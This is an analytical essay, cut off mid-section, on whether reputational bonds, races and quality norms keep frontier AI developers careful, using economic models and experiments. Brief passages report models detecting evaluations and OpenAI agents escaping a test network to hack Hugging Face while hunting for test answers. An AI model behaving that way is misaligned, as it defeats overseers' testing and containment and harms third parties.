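# Can reputation keep frontier AI developers careful? Reputational bonds, shared stakes and quality norms

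## What a reputational bond is and which developers it might bind

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. Suppose one has just finished a model. It can release the model this week or spend two more months testing whether the model helps people break into computer networks or takes actions its users never asked for.

A developer earns money sooner by releasing a model now. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told investors in the draft prospectus for its stock-market listing that new models drive its customers' usage and so its revenue, as Wang and Soni reported in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). Two months of testing delays that income by two months, or longer if customers switch to a rival's model in the meantime. The tests also cost money and may find nothing.

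The company also risks losing the trust it has built up. Customers who think a developer is careful will give its models access to their files and code, and may pay it more than they would pay an unknown supplier. The margin above cost that customers pay a trusted supplier is the quality premium. If the hastily released model does some damage, and a journalist discovers that the developer skipped tests it had promised to run, some customers will leave and the developer will lose the premium they paid. If it expects to lose more in this way over the coming years than it would earn in the two months, it will test, even if nobody at the company cares about safety for its own sake.

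A developer's reputational bond is the future profit and trust it would forfeit if others found that it had broken a promise of quality or safety. The term is an analogy to the deposit that a contractor hands over and loses if the job goes unfinished. The analogy is loose, because nobody holds a reputational bond and no judge rules on when the company forfeits it. Customers, investors and others decide that for themselves, based on whatever they know.

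In the last week of September 2026, OpenAI held back a new model after poor results in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). That alone doesn't show that a reputational bond was at work, since OpenAI's managers may have feared the harm itself, a lawsuit or a regulator. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) often treat AI companies as if they cared only about profit. They don't find this plausible, but use it as a worst case. The same assumption is useful here because the bond matters most when conscience isn't enough to keep a developer careful. Anthropic seems unsure how well the bond works. It told investors that the market will reward trustworthy AI, but Wang and Soni found that the same draft admits the returns on its safety spending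 are unclear.

### What buyers can and cannot judge

Losing trust is a threat only if somebody can tell careful developers from careless ones. Economists sort the qualities of goods by whether and when buyers can judge them. Buyers can inspect some qualities before they pay, such as an AI model's price, the speed of its answers and whether it accepts images. They can judge other qualities only by using the product. For example, a company learns over some weeks whether the programs that a coding model writes keep running in its own systems. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes as an example of goods that buyers can inspect and wine as an example of goods they learn about by use.

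A credence quality is one that buyers cannot judge even after using the product. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term. Whether a farmer grew a carrot organically is a credence quality, because the eater can't taste the difference. Much of AI safety consists of credence qualities too. A firm could use a model to write marketing copy for a year without learning whether the developer had thoroughly tested if it could help with biological weapons.

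Buyers of such goods have some ways to check on sellers. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) begins with the advice to have the mechanic put the replaced part in the trunk of the car. The old part is evidence that the mechanic replaced something, but it takes more expertise to tell whether the part needed replacing. Similarly, a published test result is good evidence that the developer ran a test but weaker evidence that it ran the right one.

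The comparison makes AI look better than it is, though, because the mechanic knows what is wrong with the car, while a frontier developer may not know what is wrong with its model. Anthropic conceded in its draft prospectus that models may notice when they are being evaluated, which limits its ability to assess their safety. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, likewise find that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often distinguish tests from real use. So a developer can break a promise of safety while sincerely believing that it has kept it. Fear for its reputation can make a developer look harder for faults, but it can't make the developer fix faults it doesn't find.

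Research on credence goods gives little reason to rely on reputation. Dulleck and colleagues ran laboratory markets with 936 participants, testing every combination of four features: liability (the seller must provide sufficient quality); verifiability (the seller must charge for what he provided); competition between sellers; and reputation (buyers can recognise a seller they have met before). Liability had a crucial effect on efficiency, while reputation had little. In *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, Chiu and Karni (2020) show theoretically that no equilibrium is free of fraud when customers lack the expertise to assess a service before or after buying it.

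It's hard to know how far the experiment applies to AI. The buyers knew only how a seller had treated them, whereas AI customers can also learn from the news how a developer has treated others. But the buyers could tell when the quality they got was too low, and AI customers usually can't tell when a product's safety is.

### Customers and everyone else

Reliability is part of product quality, and customers notice when it fails. They may never notice a safety failure that causes only third-party harm, meaning damage to people other than the company and its customers. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* recounts an incident that ordinary users of OpenAI's products could have missed. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped their test network and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source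 models, while looking for the answers to a test.

Often the same fault threatens both customers and bystanders. Askell and colleagues use the example of a brake problem for which Volkswagen recalled over 8,000 vehicles in 2018. Bad brakes endanger both drivers and pedestrians, so a driver who looks after himself protects pedestrians too. With AI, the interests of customers and bystanders do not always overlap in this way. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude Code tool to try to infiltrate roughly 30 targets. Anthropic cited the incident in its filing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. A model that carries out instructions more skilfully is a better product for a hacker. Honest customers may still object to such misuse, out of conscience or because they suspect that they could be the next targets, but their own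 experience of the model gives them no reason to object.

### Where the term comes from

"Reputational bonding" is a term from finance. Foreign companies that list their shares in New York agree to follow US securities law. One explanation for why they do this is legal bonding, in which the insiders who run a company make their promises to shareholders believable by exposing themselves to American regulators and lawsuits. Siegel (2005), in *Can foreign firms bond themselves effectively by renting US securities laws?*, found that neither the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, nor minority shareholders had enforced the law effectively against these firms. In Mexico, some insiders exploited the weak enforcement with impunity. Others came through an economic downturn with a clean reputation and then had privileged long-term access to outside finance. Siegel concluded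 that reputation with investors explained the success of such listings better than legal restraint did.

Licht later returned to the question with three co-authors in *What Makes the Bonding Stick?* (Licht, Poliquin and colleagues, 2017). The paper studies an unexpected 2010 US Supreme Court ruling that stopped investors who had traded a foreign firm's shares outside the United States from joining American class actions. If investors had valued the threat of those lawsuits, share prices should have fallen. They rose or showed no significant change, and the quality of the firms' disclosure held steady. The SEC went on bringing cases about as often as before, so this is evidence about private lawsuits more than about law in general. The question also remains disputed, since Doidge and colleagues, quoted in the paper, hold that US law and its enforcement restrain insiders more than the scrutiny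 of financial analysts does.

Some of this carries over to AI. Bengio and colleagues describe most efforts to manage AI risk as still voluntary, so there is little law here too. Frontier developers also need enormous sums of other people's money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion, based on his reading of the registration statement it made public in October. The Mexican firms earned their reputations in a downturn, when cheating must have tempted them most. For an AI developer, the comparable moment comes when a rival is about to overtake it.

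Other parts of the Mexican case do not carry over to AI. In Mexico, the investors who were cheated also decided who got finance next, while a hospital that suffers an AI-assisted cyberattack may have no dealings with the developer. When insiders strip a company of its assets, the loss shows in its accounts, but a skipped safety test may leave no trace. Investors can also learn from a fraud and lend more wisely afterwards, but Askell and colleagues point out that waiting to see which AI systems fail is a poor plan if the failure could be catastrophic or irreversible.

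### The developers and the people they depend on

In late 2026 the main frontier developers are Anthropic, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google (with its laboratory Google DeepMind) and xAI, which Elon Musk's company SpaceX owns. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) compares these four as rivals. Most lists also include Meta.

All five have published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which risks the developer tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. A typical framework names dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and commits the company to stronger safeguards, or to a halt, when a model comes close to having them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies with such a framework, none of them Chinese. A framework supports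 the reputational bond by putting the developer's promise in writing, which gives outsiders something definite to hold it to.

Losing its business customers would hurt Anthropic more than losing any other audience. Two of them brought in nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025, and the Los Angeles Times notes that neither is tied to a long-term contract. Customers who can leave so easily have power over a developer, but they can also leave over price, which makes it hard for the developer to keep charging a premium for trust. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes one chief executive who calls the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential".

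Consumers matter more to OpenAI than to Anthropic. In MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*, the Emarketer analyst Nate Elliott says Claude has a solid base of business users but is not competitive in the consumer market.

Investors supply the capital, and once a company lists its shares, they can sell them on any trading day if its reputation suffers. SpaceX listed in June 2026 and Anthropic has filed to list, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has signalled that it will hold off. Mowshowitz expects a special class of share to leave Anthropic's founders largely in control, so selling may be the only way its shareholders can put pressure on the company.

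Staff are few but hard to replace, and they may know which tests the company actually ran. Anthropic lists the loss of key employees among its risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Governments both buy AI and regulate it. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so breaking that commitment in California is a legal matter as well as a reputational one.

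The companies depend on these audiences in different ways. AI is nearly all of Anthropic's and OpenAI's business. Google, Meta and SpaceX also earn money from other businesses, so they have more to lose in total, though an AI scandal may leave much of that other business unharmed.

### Five conditions

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) worked out when a company will keep a promise that no court enforces. They assumed that managers place no value on honesty, and that buyers all learn of any cheating at once and never come back. They found that even then, the company cheats unless the profit from future sales outweighs the gain from cheating. Their reasoning yields four conditions for a developer's own bond, and a bond shared by several developers needs a fifth.

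1. The developer has something to lose. A supplier that sells at cost gives up no profit when its customers go.
2. The loss is larger than the gain from speed. Rivals raise that gain, and some developers hedge their promises accordingly with a matching clause, a term that lets a developer relax a safeguard if a rival proceeds without it.
3. Carelessness comes to light. Klein and Leffler could assume this, but for credence qualities somebody has to go and look. One candidate is an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access to its internal models, data and staff.
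4. An audience punishes carelessness. Economists measure this by the reputational penalty, the loss of value after misconduct beyond fines, damages and repair costs. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* lists legal liability, tighter regulation, security costs, slower deployments and damaged trust among business customers as ways in which a failure could hurt investors. Of these, the damaged trust is the clearest case of a reputational penalty.
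5. For a shared bond, something stops free-riding.

The fifth condition arises because outsiders do not always tell one developer from another. They also hold beliefs about the whole industry, known as its collective reputation, and each developer's conduct affects those beliefs. Economists call it a spillover when one company's conduct helps or harms its rivals. Anthropic warned in its filing that a serious incident with any company's frontier AI could bring "broad reputational damage to the AI industry", public backlash and sweeping regulation.

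A shared loss of this kind gives every developer a reason to want the others to be careful, but a weaker reason to be careful itself. Klein and Leffler observe in a footnote that quality declines when buyers cannot identify who made a product, because the maker of a bad one bears only part of the lost sales and the rest of the industry bears the remainder. Each maker can then free-ride, enjoying a good collective reputation without taking the care that sustains it. An industry can try to stop this through a self-regulatory body, which it runs or funds, and which sets standards for members and may inspect and punish them. Because members can ignore or leave such a body, its designers often also want a government backstop, a public authority that can act when self-regulation fails.

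## How to calculate what a developer loses by cutting corners

Economists can quantify the first two of these conditions, that a developer has something to lose and that the loss is larger than the gain from speed. The method comes from Klein and Leffler. *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983) developed it further. Both papers are about ordinary goods with qualities that buyers can't check before they pay, such as the quietness of a motor.

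### Why a careful seller needs a margin

Suppose competition has pushed the price of a careful product down to what careful work costs. One seller cuts corners but charges the same price. It keeps the saving for one round, until its customers find out and leave. It was making no profit on those customers, so it loses nothing when they go. Klein and Leffler conclude that at this price every seller cheats. Buyers can work this out, so they pay only for the low quality that they can verify in advance. Nobody offers high quality, even if some buyers would have paid its full cost.

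At a higher price, the seller has a profit to lose in every later round. But the higher price also makes cheating more profitable, because a cheat collects it too and can sell extra units before buyers find out. Klein and Leffler show that above some price, the lost future profit normally outweighs the gain from cheating, unless the cheat can expand its output enormously. At an interest rate of 5%, the increase would have to be more than 20 times what it would sell honestly. Few factories could do that. An AI developer might come closer, since copying a model costs almost nothing, but every answer takes computing power, and no developer has an unlimited supply.

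Shapiro explains why a profit like this can last without newcomers competing it away. Buyers don't trust a newcomer, so it must sell careful work at the price of careless work, at a loss, until they have seen its quality. The later premium only repays that loss, so over its whole life the seller earns an ordinary return, part of it on the money it invested in its reputation.

### The condition, step by step

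Suppose a developer is considering cutting corners for one year. Its customers pay it p a year. Careful work costs cH a year and careless work costs cL, so cutting corners saves cH − cL. If the developer cuts corners, there is a chance q each year that somebody exposes it, after which it loses all its business for good. The interest rate is r.

1. It gains cH − cL straight away.
2. With chance q, it loses the profit of p − cH that it would have made next year and in every year after that.
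3. A yearly sum that goes on forever is worth that sum divided by r today. (At 10% interest, 10 a year is worth 100, because 100 in the bank yields 10 a year.) So the developer risks losing (p − cH)/r, and its expected loss is q times that.
4. Care pays if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain: q(p − cH)/r ≥ cH − cL.

Multiplying both sides by r/q gives the bond condition:

p − cH ≥ (r/q)(cH − cL)

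The left side is the quality premium the developer earns, and the right side is the smallest premium that will keep it careful. The condition is the same if the developer cuts corners every year instead of once.

Suppose carelessness saves a developer $20 million a year and the interest rate is 10%. If exposure is certain, a premium of $2 million a year is enough to keep the developer careful. If the chance of exposure is 10% a year, the premium has to be $20 million a year. At 2%, it has to be $100 million a year, five times what carelessness saves.

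Klein and Leffler assumed that carelessness is always exposed. The working-paper version of Shapiro's article, Shapiro (1980), *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, drops that assumption and reaches a condition of the same form. Shapiro cites safety features as an example of qualities that are hard to detect even after purchase. He also considers delayed exposure. If carelessness is sure to come out but only after three years, the premium in the example rises from $2 million to about $6.6 million, because the developer collects three years of savings before it loses any customers.

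Klein and Leffler also note that the required premium may be more than the extra quality is worth to buyers, in which case nobody sells the better product. With a 2% chance of exposure, customers would have to pay $120 million a year more for the careful product than for the careless one, with $20 million covering the care itself and $100 million keeping the developer from cutting corners. A bank might pay its share of that for its own protection, but it's hard to see who would pay it for tests that mostly protect strangers.

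A minimum standard can secure the same care at a lower premium, because it limits how bad the work can get before a regulator steps in, and so how much a developer can save by cheating. If the law made every developer do half of the extra work, the saving would fall to $10 million and every premium in the example would halve. Shapiro uses this to argue for minimum standards even where nobody deceives buyers, though he acknowledges that they hurt buyers who would have preferred the cheaper, worse product. Regulating AI can therefore make a reputational bond more effective, provided the regulator can detect breaches of the minimum better than customers can.

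### Which costs to count

A developer that reports a loss can still have a reputational bond. In Klein and Leffler's theory, the price has to exceed only the costs that a seller could recover by leaving the business. Money the seller has spent and can't get back works as collateral. In one of their examples, a franchise chain owns the land under its outlets, so a franchisee who fits out the building and then cheats loses the fittings along with the lease. Signs with the firm's name and advertising work similarly, because they are worth little once customers have gone.

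The cost of training an AI model looks like collateral of this kind. The developer has already spent the money and recovers it mainly by selling access. If customers pay more than it costs to run the model, the developer has something to lose, even if its accounts show a loss. *Reputation and Product Quality* (Rogerson, 1983) also found that higher fixed costs can lead to higher quality when buyers judge quality imperfectly even after use. But a frontier developer soon has to train another model, and it hasn't yet spent that money. The profit it would forfeit is what remains after paying for future models too, which may be much less than its margin on the current one. A disgraced developer could also recover some of the value of its chips and data centres if rivals want to buy them.

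Outsiders also need to know the seller's costs, as Rasmusen and Perri (2001) point out. A high price keeps a seller honest only if it leaves enough profit, and buyers who don't know the costs can't tell whether a high price reflects profit or inefficiency. Klein and Leffler's answer is that a seller can advertise or furnish its shops lavishly, to show that it has sunk money it could recoup only by staying in business. A listed company must also publish accounts, but these are unlikely to show how much it would save by testing less.

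### Adding a prize for being first

The calculation so far includes only the money a developer saves by being careless. For a frontier developer, the larger temptation is to release its model before a rival does. Suppose releasing first brings a one-off gain W, on top of the yearly saving.

Assume that evidence of a shortcut survives, so that once the developer has taken one, somebody may expose it in any later year, again with chance q. It then has no reason to reform, because further shortcuts save money and add no risk. Its income of p − cL lasts until somebody exposes it, and counting the current year, that stream is worth (p − cL)(1 + r)/(r + q). A careful developer's income never stops and is worth (p − cH)(1 + r)/r. Care pays if

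(p − cH)(1 + r)/r ≥ W + (p − cL)(1 + r)/(r + q)

which rearranges to

p − cH ≥ (r/q)[(cH − cL) + W(r + q)/(1 + r)]

If being first is worth $200 million and the chance of exposure is 10%, the required premium rises from $20 million to about $56 million.

That figure depends heavily on whether old shortcuts can still be discovered. If somebody can expose a shortcut only in the year the developer takes it, the developer can rush one release, collect the prize and go back to careful work. The condition then becomes p − cH ≥ (r/q)(cH − cL + W), and the required premium is $220 million.

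| Chance of exposure per year | Required premium with no prize | With a prize of 200, if old shortcuts can still come to light | With a prize of 200, if they cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 22 | 22 |
| 10% | 20 | 56 | 220 |
| 2% | 100 | 209 | 1,100 |

(All amounts are in millions of dollars; the premiums are per year.)

A rule that developers must keep their test records would therefore do some good even if nobody read them at the time. The table also suggests that making exposure more likely does more than making care cheaper. Once the prize is 200, halving the $20 million saving hardly changes the right-hand column, but raising the chance of exposure from 2% to 10% cuts every figure in that column by four-fifths.

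### What breaks the calculation

A company rarely loses all its business when it is caught cutting corners. If customers withdraw only a quarter of their business, the developer in the basic example needs four times the premium, or $80 million instead of $20 million at a 10% chance of exposure. Customers who have built their own products on a developer's model may well forgive more than the theory assumes.

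The calculation also assumes that the developer expects to be in business indefinitely. In a footnote, Klein and Leffler consider a seller whose last year everybody knows. The seller will cheat that year because it has no later sales to lose. Buyers foresee this and pay only for low quality that year, so the seller has nothing to lose by cheating the year before either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so no premium works. If nobody knows when the business will end, a premium can still work, but it has to be larger. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that the developer's business ends for some unrelated reason, such as running out of money or a new technology making its models obsolete. The required premium then rises from $20 million to $75 million.

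By contrast, Klein and Leffler observe that a firm expecting more demand needs a smaller premium, because it has more future sales to lose. If the developer's yearly profit grows by 5%, it needs a premium of only about $9.5 million this year. AI developers are growing fast but may not survive, so the standard figure could be too high or too low for them.

The worst case is a lead so decisive that later trade no longer matters. A developer might believe that the first company to build some very capable system will end up far ahead of everyone else, which makes W enormous for that developer. If W is $10 billion, the required premium is over $1.8 billion a year, even if old shortcuts can still be discovered and the chance of exposure is 10%. The developer may also believe that a careful company would lose its customers to whoever got there first, which shrinks the reward it expects for care.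 These beliefs needn't be true to have this effect. Models of technology races describe what several developers do when each reasons this way.

### Whether more rivals help

It seems natural that customers can discipline a seller only if they can buy elsewhere. *Reputation and Competition* (Hörner, 2002) gives a less obvious reason for this, starting from an argument by the economist Bengt Holmström. If a monopolist always works hard, its customers become convinced after some years that it is a good firm. When one of its products fails, they blame bad luck and keep paying nearly as much as before. The firm's excellent reputation therefore removes its incentive to keep working hard.

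Hörner shows how competition can solve this. In his model, good firms choose between high and low effort, while bad firms always make a low effort. Even a high effort sometimes produces a bad result. Customers can switch freely, so they compare their firm with its rivals and may leave a firm they still think well of. In the equilibria he focuses on, they leave after one bad experience, so only firms that have never failed stay in business. Good firms with bad luck lose their customers, but the threat of this keeps the other good firms making a high effort. Firms can't win customers by cutting prices, because customers take a lower price as a sign that the firm no longer has enough at stake to make an effort.

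Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, is less encouraging. A firm that cuts its price slightly, but still charges enough to make its promise of quality credible, can take customers from its rivals. Klein and Leffler ruled out this fight for market share by assuming that every firm can sell as much as it likes at the going price. When firms compete for customers, each has a reason to undercut the premium that keeps them all careful, and the premium can disappear.

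The two arguments are compatible, because rivals affect both what a firm earns when customers trust it and what it earns when they don't, and the incentive to be careful is the difference between the two. A monopolist might earn 100 with a good reputation and 80 with a bad one, since its customers have no alternative, which makes the incentive 20. With three sellers, a trusted firm might earn 60 and a distrusted one nothing. With thirty, a trusted firm might earn 5 and a distrusted one still nothing. The incentive in this example is strongest with a few sellers, but with other numbers it could rise or fall steadily as sellers are added.

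Frontier AI has only a few sellers, which seems like the favourable case. Some customers can also leave easily because no long-term contract ties them to one developer. Falling prices are harder to interpret, since the premium may survive if prices fall because computing has become cheaper, but the bond is shrinking if they fall because rivals are undercutting one another.

Hörner's account probably fits the faults that customers notice, such as a coding model that breaks their programs. But it assumes that customers see the result of every purchase, and AI customers wouldn't notice if a developer skipped testing whether its model can help with biological weapons. For this kind of safety, easy switching mainly lets customers follow the lowest price, and Kranton's pessimism seems more accurate. More rivals may therefore make AI models more reliable for the people who buy them while weakening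 the incentive to protect everyone else.

### A model of an AI provider and its business customers

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) applies economic theory directly to AI. In its model, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing "downstream" firms, which build on the provider's product. For example, travel agencies might use the language model as a chatbot. The chatbot cuts their costs, but it sometimes gives a customer unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, which damages the agency's reputation.

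The game has four stages. First, the provider decides how much to spend on safety, for example by collecting data for extra training. Each firm then bargains with the provider over an access fee. Next, each firm decides how much to spend on its own further safety training. Finally, the firms compete for customers. Accidents become rarer as safety data accumulates, though each addition helps less. A firm's own data is more useful to it than the provider's because it is more specific to the firm's business, but the provider's data helps all the firms.

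Tsoy assumes that the provider has no liability for accidents and loses no reputation from them, because it doesn't fully control how the firms use the model. The provider invests in safety only because the firms will pay a higher fee for a safer model.

The downstream firms spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because part of what each firm gains from safety comes at its rivals' expense. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, which lets it take sales from them.

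The provider may spend too little, because bargaining gives it only part of the value its spending creates. For example, the firms might pay by subscription and still do some safety work of their own. If the provider then has half the bargaining power, and its data transfers to the firms' tasks with an exponent of one half (so 100 units of its data are worth 10 of a firm's own), Tsoy's formulas imply that the provider collects only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. The firms would gain collectively by paying it to collect more, but nobody arranges this because each firm negotiates separately.

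In that case the shortfall costs money but doesn't reduce safety, because each firm tops up the provider's work to the same target level. The provider's choice affects the final level of safety only when the provider does so much that the firms add nothing.

Tsoy also sketches a market with several providers, in which fees fall but investment in safety stays the same. In Klein and Leffler, a thinner margin makes a seller less careful. The results differ because Tsoy's firms know how much the provider has spent on safety when they negotiate the fee. The provider can't promise one level and deliver another, so it needs no premium to keep it honest, though it may still underinvest. A developer whose customers can't see what it did may underinvest too, and a thin margin also gives it less reason to keep its promises. Competing providers also need something that makes switching difficult, or they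 will cut fees until none of them earns anything and they leave the market.

Regulators in the model have several options:

- **A minimum safety level for the firms' products** changes nothing if it is below what they would choose anyway. A higher minimum makes them safer and never leads the provider to invest less, but if it is too strict, firms may stop using the AI.
- **Audits that hold the provider to a minimum** make it do more and the firms less, without reducing the total. While the firms still do some of the work, a moderate minimum can also raise the industry's profits, because it corrects the provider's underinvestment. An excessive one may drive the provider out of the market.
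- **Larger fines for accidents** increase investment and lower profits.
- **Subsidies** increase investment without hurting profits, but somebody has to fund them. They should go to the firms if the firms are still investing, and otherwise to the provider.

Tsoy finds that if the regulator only moves existing liability from the firms to the provider, the provider passes the cost on in higher fees and nobody's investment changes. Adding new liability for the provider does increase investment, as long as the provider can avoid most of the extra cost by making the model safer. An earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, with a single downstream firm, had found that weak regulation could reduce safety. Tsoy doesn't find this, and attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining.

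These results are about everyday errors. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that access to AI doesn't let one firm drive its competitors out of the market. He also assumes perfect enforcement, with audits that work and fines large enough that nobody evades them. The same calculation applies to a regulator that rarely catches anyone as to the customers in the bond condition. If the chance of detection is 2%, a fine has to be 50 times the gain from breaking the rule to deter a company that cares only about profit.

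## Whether safety commitments hold when a rival may get ahead

In the bond condition, the prize for being first was a fixed sum, and rivals did not respond to one developer's decision. Real rivals do respond, so if one developer cuts a month of testing, the others may cut a month too to avoid falling behind. They would then be in the same order as before, each with a less tested model.

### How a race wears down precautions

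*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

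A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A company that expects to lose its customers to the winner has a high e, even if it doesn't hate its rival.

Suppose there are n teams, and none knows its own capability or any other team's. A team considering lowering its safety by a small amount ε can reason as follows.

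1. Lower safety raises its score, which raises its chance of winning by ε/µ.
2. Its own win is worth s and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so taking the win from a rival gains it se. The expected gain is εse/µ.
3. It had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.
4. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss. This happens at s = µ/(en), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1.

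With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each settle at a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. Cutting safety doesn't help any team win, because all n teams make the same cut and each still has a 1/n chance of winning.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows only its own capability, or everyone's. The table applies their formulas to µ = 2, where capability can help a team up to twice as much as dropping every precaution.

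| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity makes things worse here, and so do more teams, though more teams can make things safer if capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's level of safety equals its capability lead over the second team divided by the level of enmity, e. If the second team is close behind, the leader takes hardly any precautions.

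Frontier developers are probably closest to the last column, since public test scores show roughly who is ahead. The teams in the model already predict one another's precautions correctly, so the harm comes from knowing who is ahead. The result is therefore not an argument against telling outsiders how carefully each developer works.

The model leaves out reputation, so a team that wins by skipping precautions suffers only if there is a disaster. Suppose instead that the winner also expects to lose k(1 − s) in reputation, where k is the expected penalty for taking no precautions. When no team knows any capability, the same four steps give s = (µ(1 + k)/n + k)/(e + k). For the five bitter rivals in the table, a penalty of k = 0.5 would cut the chance of disaster from 60% to about 27%.

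k is an expected penalty, so if outsiders discover only one careless winner in ten, the loss on discovery has to be five times what the successful AI is worth. A company whose main asset is that AI doesn't have that much to lose. It could face an expected penalty of this size only if outsiders caught about half of careless winners and took everything from them.

### When rivals can hold back together

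The teams in this model run a single race with a finish line. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, point out that AI development may instead be a perpetual race to stay ahead, in which developers compete repeatedly and can respond to how the others behaved before. They also concede that being first may not be an advantage, because a latecomer can build on the front-runner's research and knows more about the market.

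They describe the choice with a simple game. Two developers each decide whether to take an agreed amount of care. A developer gets a if both are careful, b if it is careful and the other isn't, c if it is careless and the other is careful, and d if both are careless. If it thinks the other will be careful with probability p, care pays when

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

Their five factors for cooperation are the five quantities in this formula:

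- **High trust:** each developer thinks the other will probably be careful (p is high).
- **Shared upside:** both do well if both are careful (a is high).
- **Low exposure:** a careful developer doesn't lose much if the other turns out to be careless (b isn't too low).
- **Low advantage:** a careless developer doesn't gain much from the other's care (c is low).
- **Shared downside:** both do badly if both are careless (d is low).

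For example, suppose a = 10, b = 0, c = 12 and d = 4. Both developers are better off if both are careful (10 each) than if both are careless (4 each), but each does better by being careless, whatever the other does. If customers punish a developer that exploits a careful rival, so that c falls to 8, a developer does better by being careful if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will be. If c falls to 4, it only has to be more than 40% sure. A reputational bond can make cooperation possible even if it is too small to make a developer careful whatever its rival does, but each developer still needs some reason to believe that the other will be careful.

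Askell and colleagues argue that drug companies, which also gain from getting to market early, don't race to the bottom because regulation, liability and market forces make them pay for more of the harm they cause. They count OpenAI's 2018 charter as an attempt to prevent such a race in AI. In it, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. In the race model, this would bring OpenAI's enmity towards that project close to zero. However, OpenAI decides which projects deserve its help.

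### People playing the race for money

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a race like this. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as rival companies developing a technology.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Choosing Safe moved a player forward one step, and choosing Unsafe moved them one and a half. Each player earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 units if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

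A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Even in the 90% group, a player could gain a lot by choosing Unsafe just once. Over nine rounds, the expected length of the race, a player who did this against a rival who always chose Safe would win the whole prize with only a 10% risk of a setback. That player could expect about 99 units, compared with 59 each for two players who always chose Safe.

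From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. The data supported neither the researchers' prediction that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60% nor their prediction that a player's general attitude to risk would help predict their choices.

The clearest other pattern was imitation. In the simpler regressions, the odds that a player chose Unsafe more than doubled if the rival had done so in the previous round. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 70% of the time.

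The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest regression, if both players had just chosen Safe, being a full step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, enough to turn a 50% chance into 57%. This result is barely significant by the usual statistical test, and it is not significant if the regression leaves out players' first-round choices. By contrast, players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again if they were further ahead. Even the imitation effect narrowly misses significance in the regression the researchers planned in advance.

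So the experiment is better evidence that carelessness spreads between rivals than that whoever is behind starts it. The players also had much less at stake than an AI developer does. The bonus was at most £5, a setback hurt only the player who had it, and there were no customers to disappoint. Still, it's plausible to worry that developers will copy their rivals' shortcuts, and some have reserved the right in writing to do so.

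### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary promises to the US government. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

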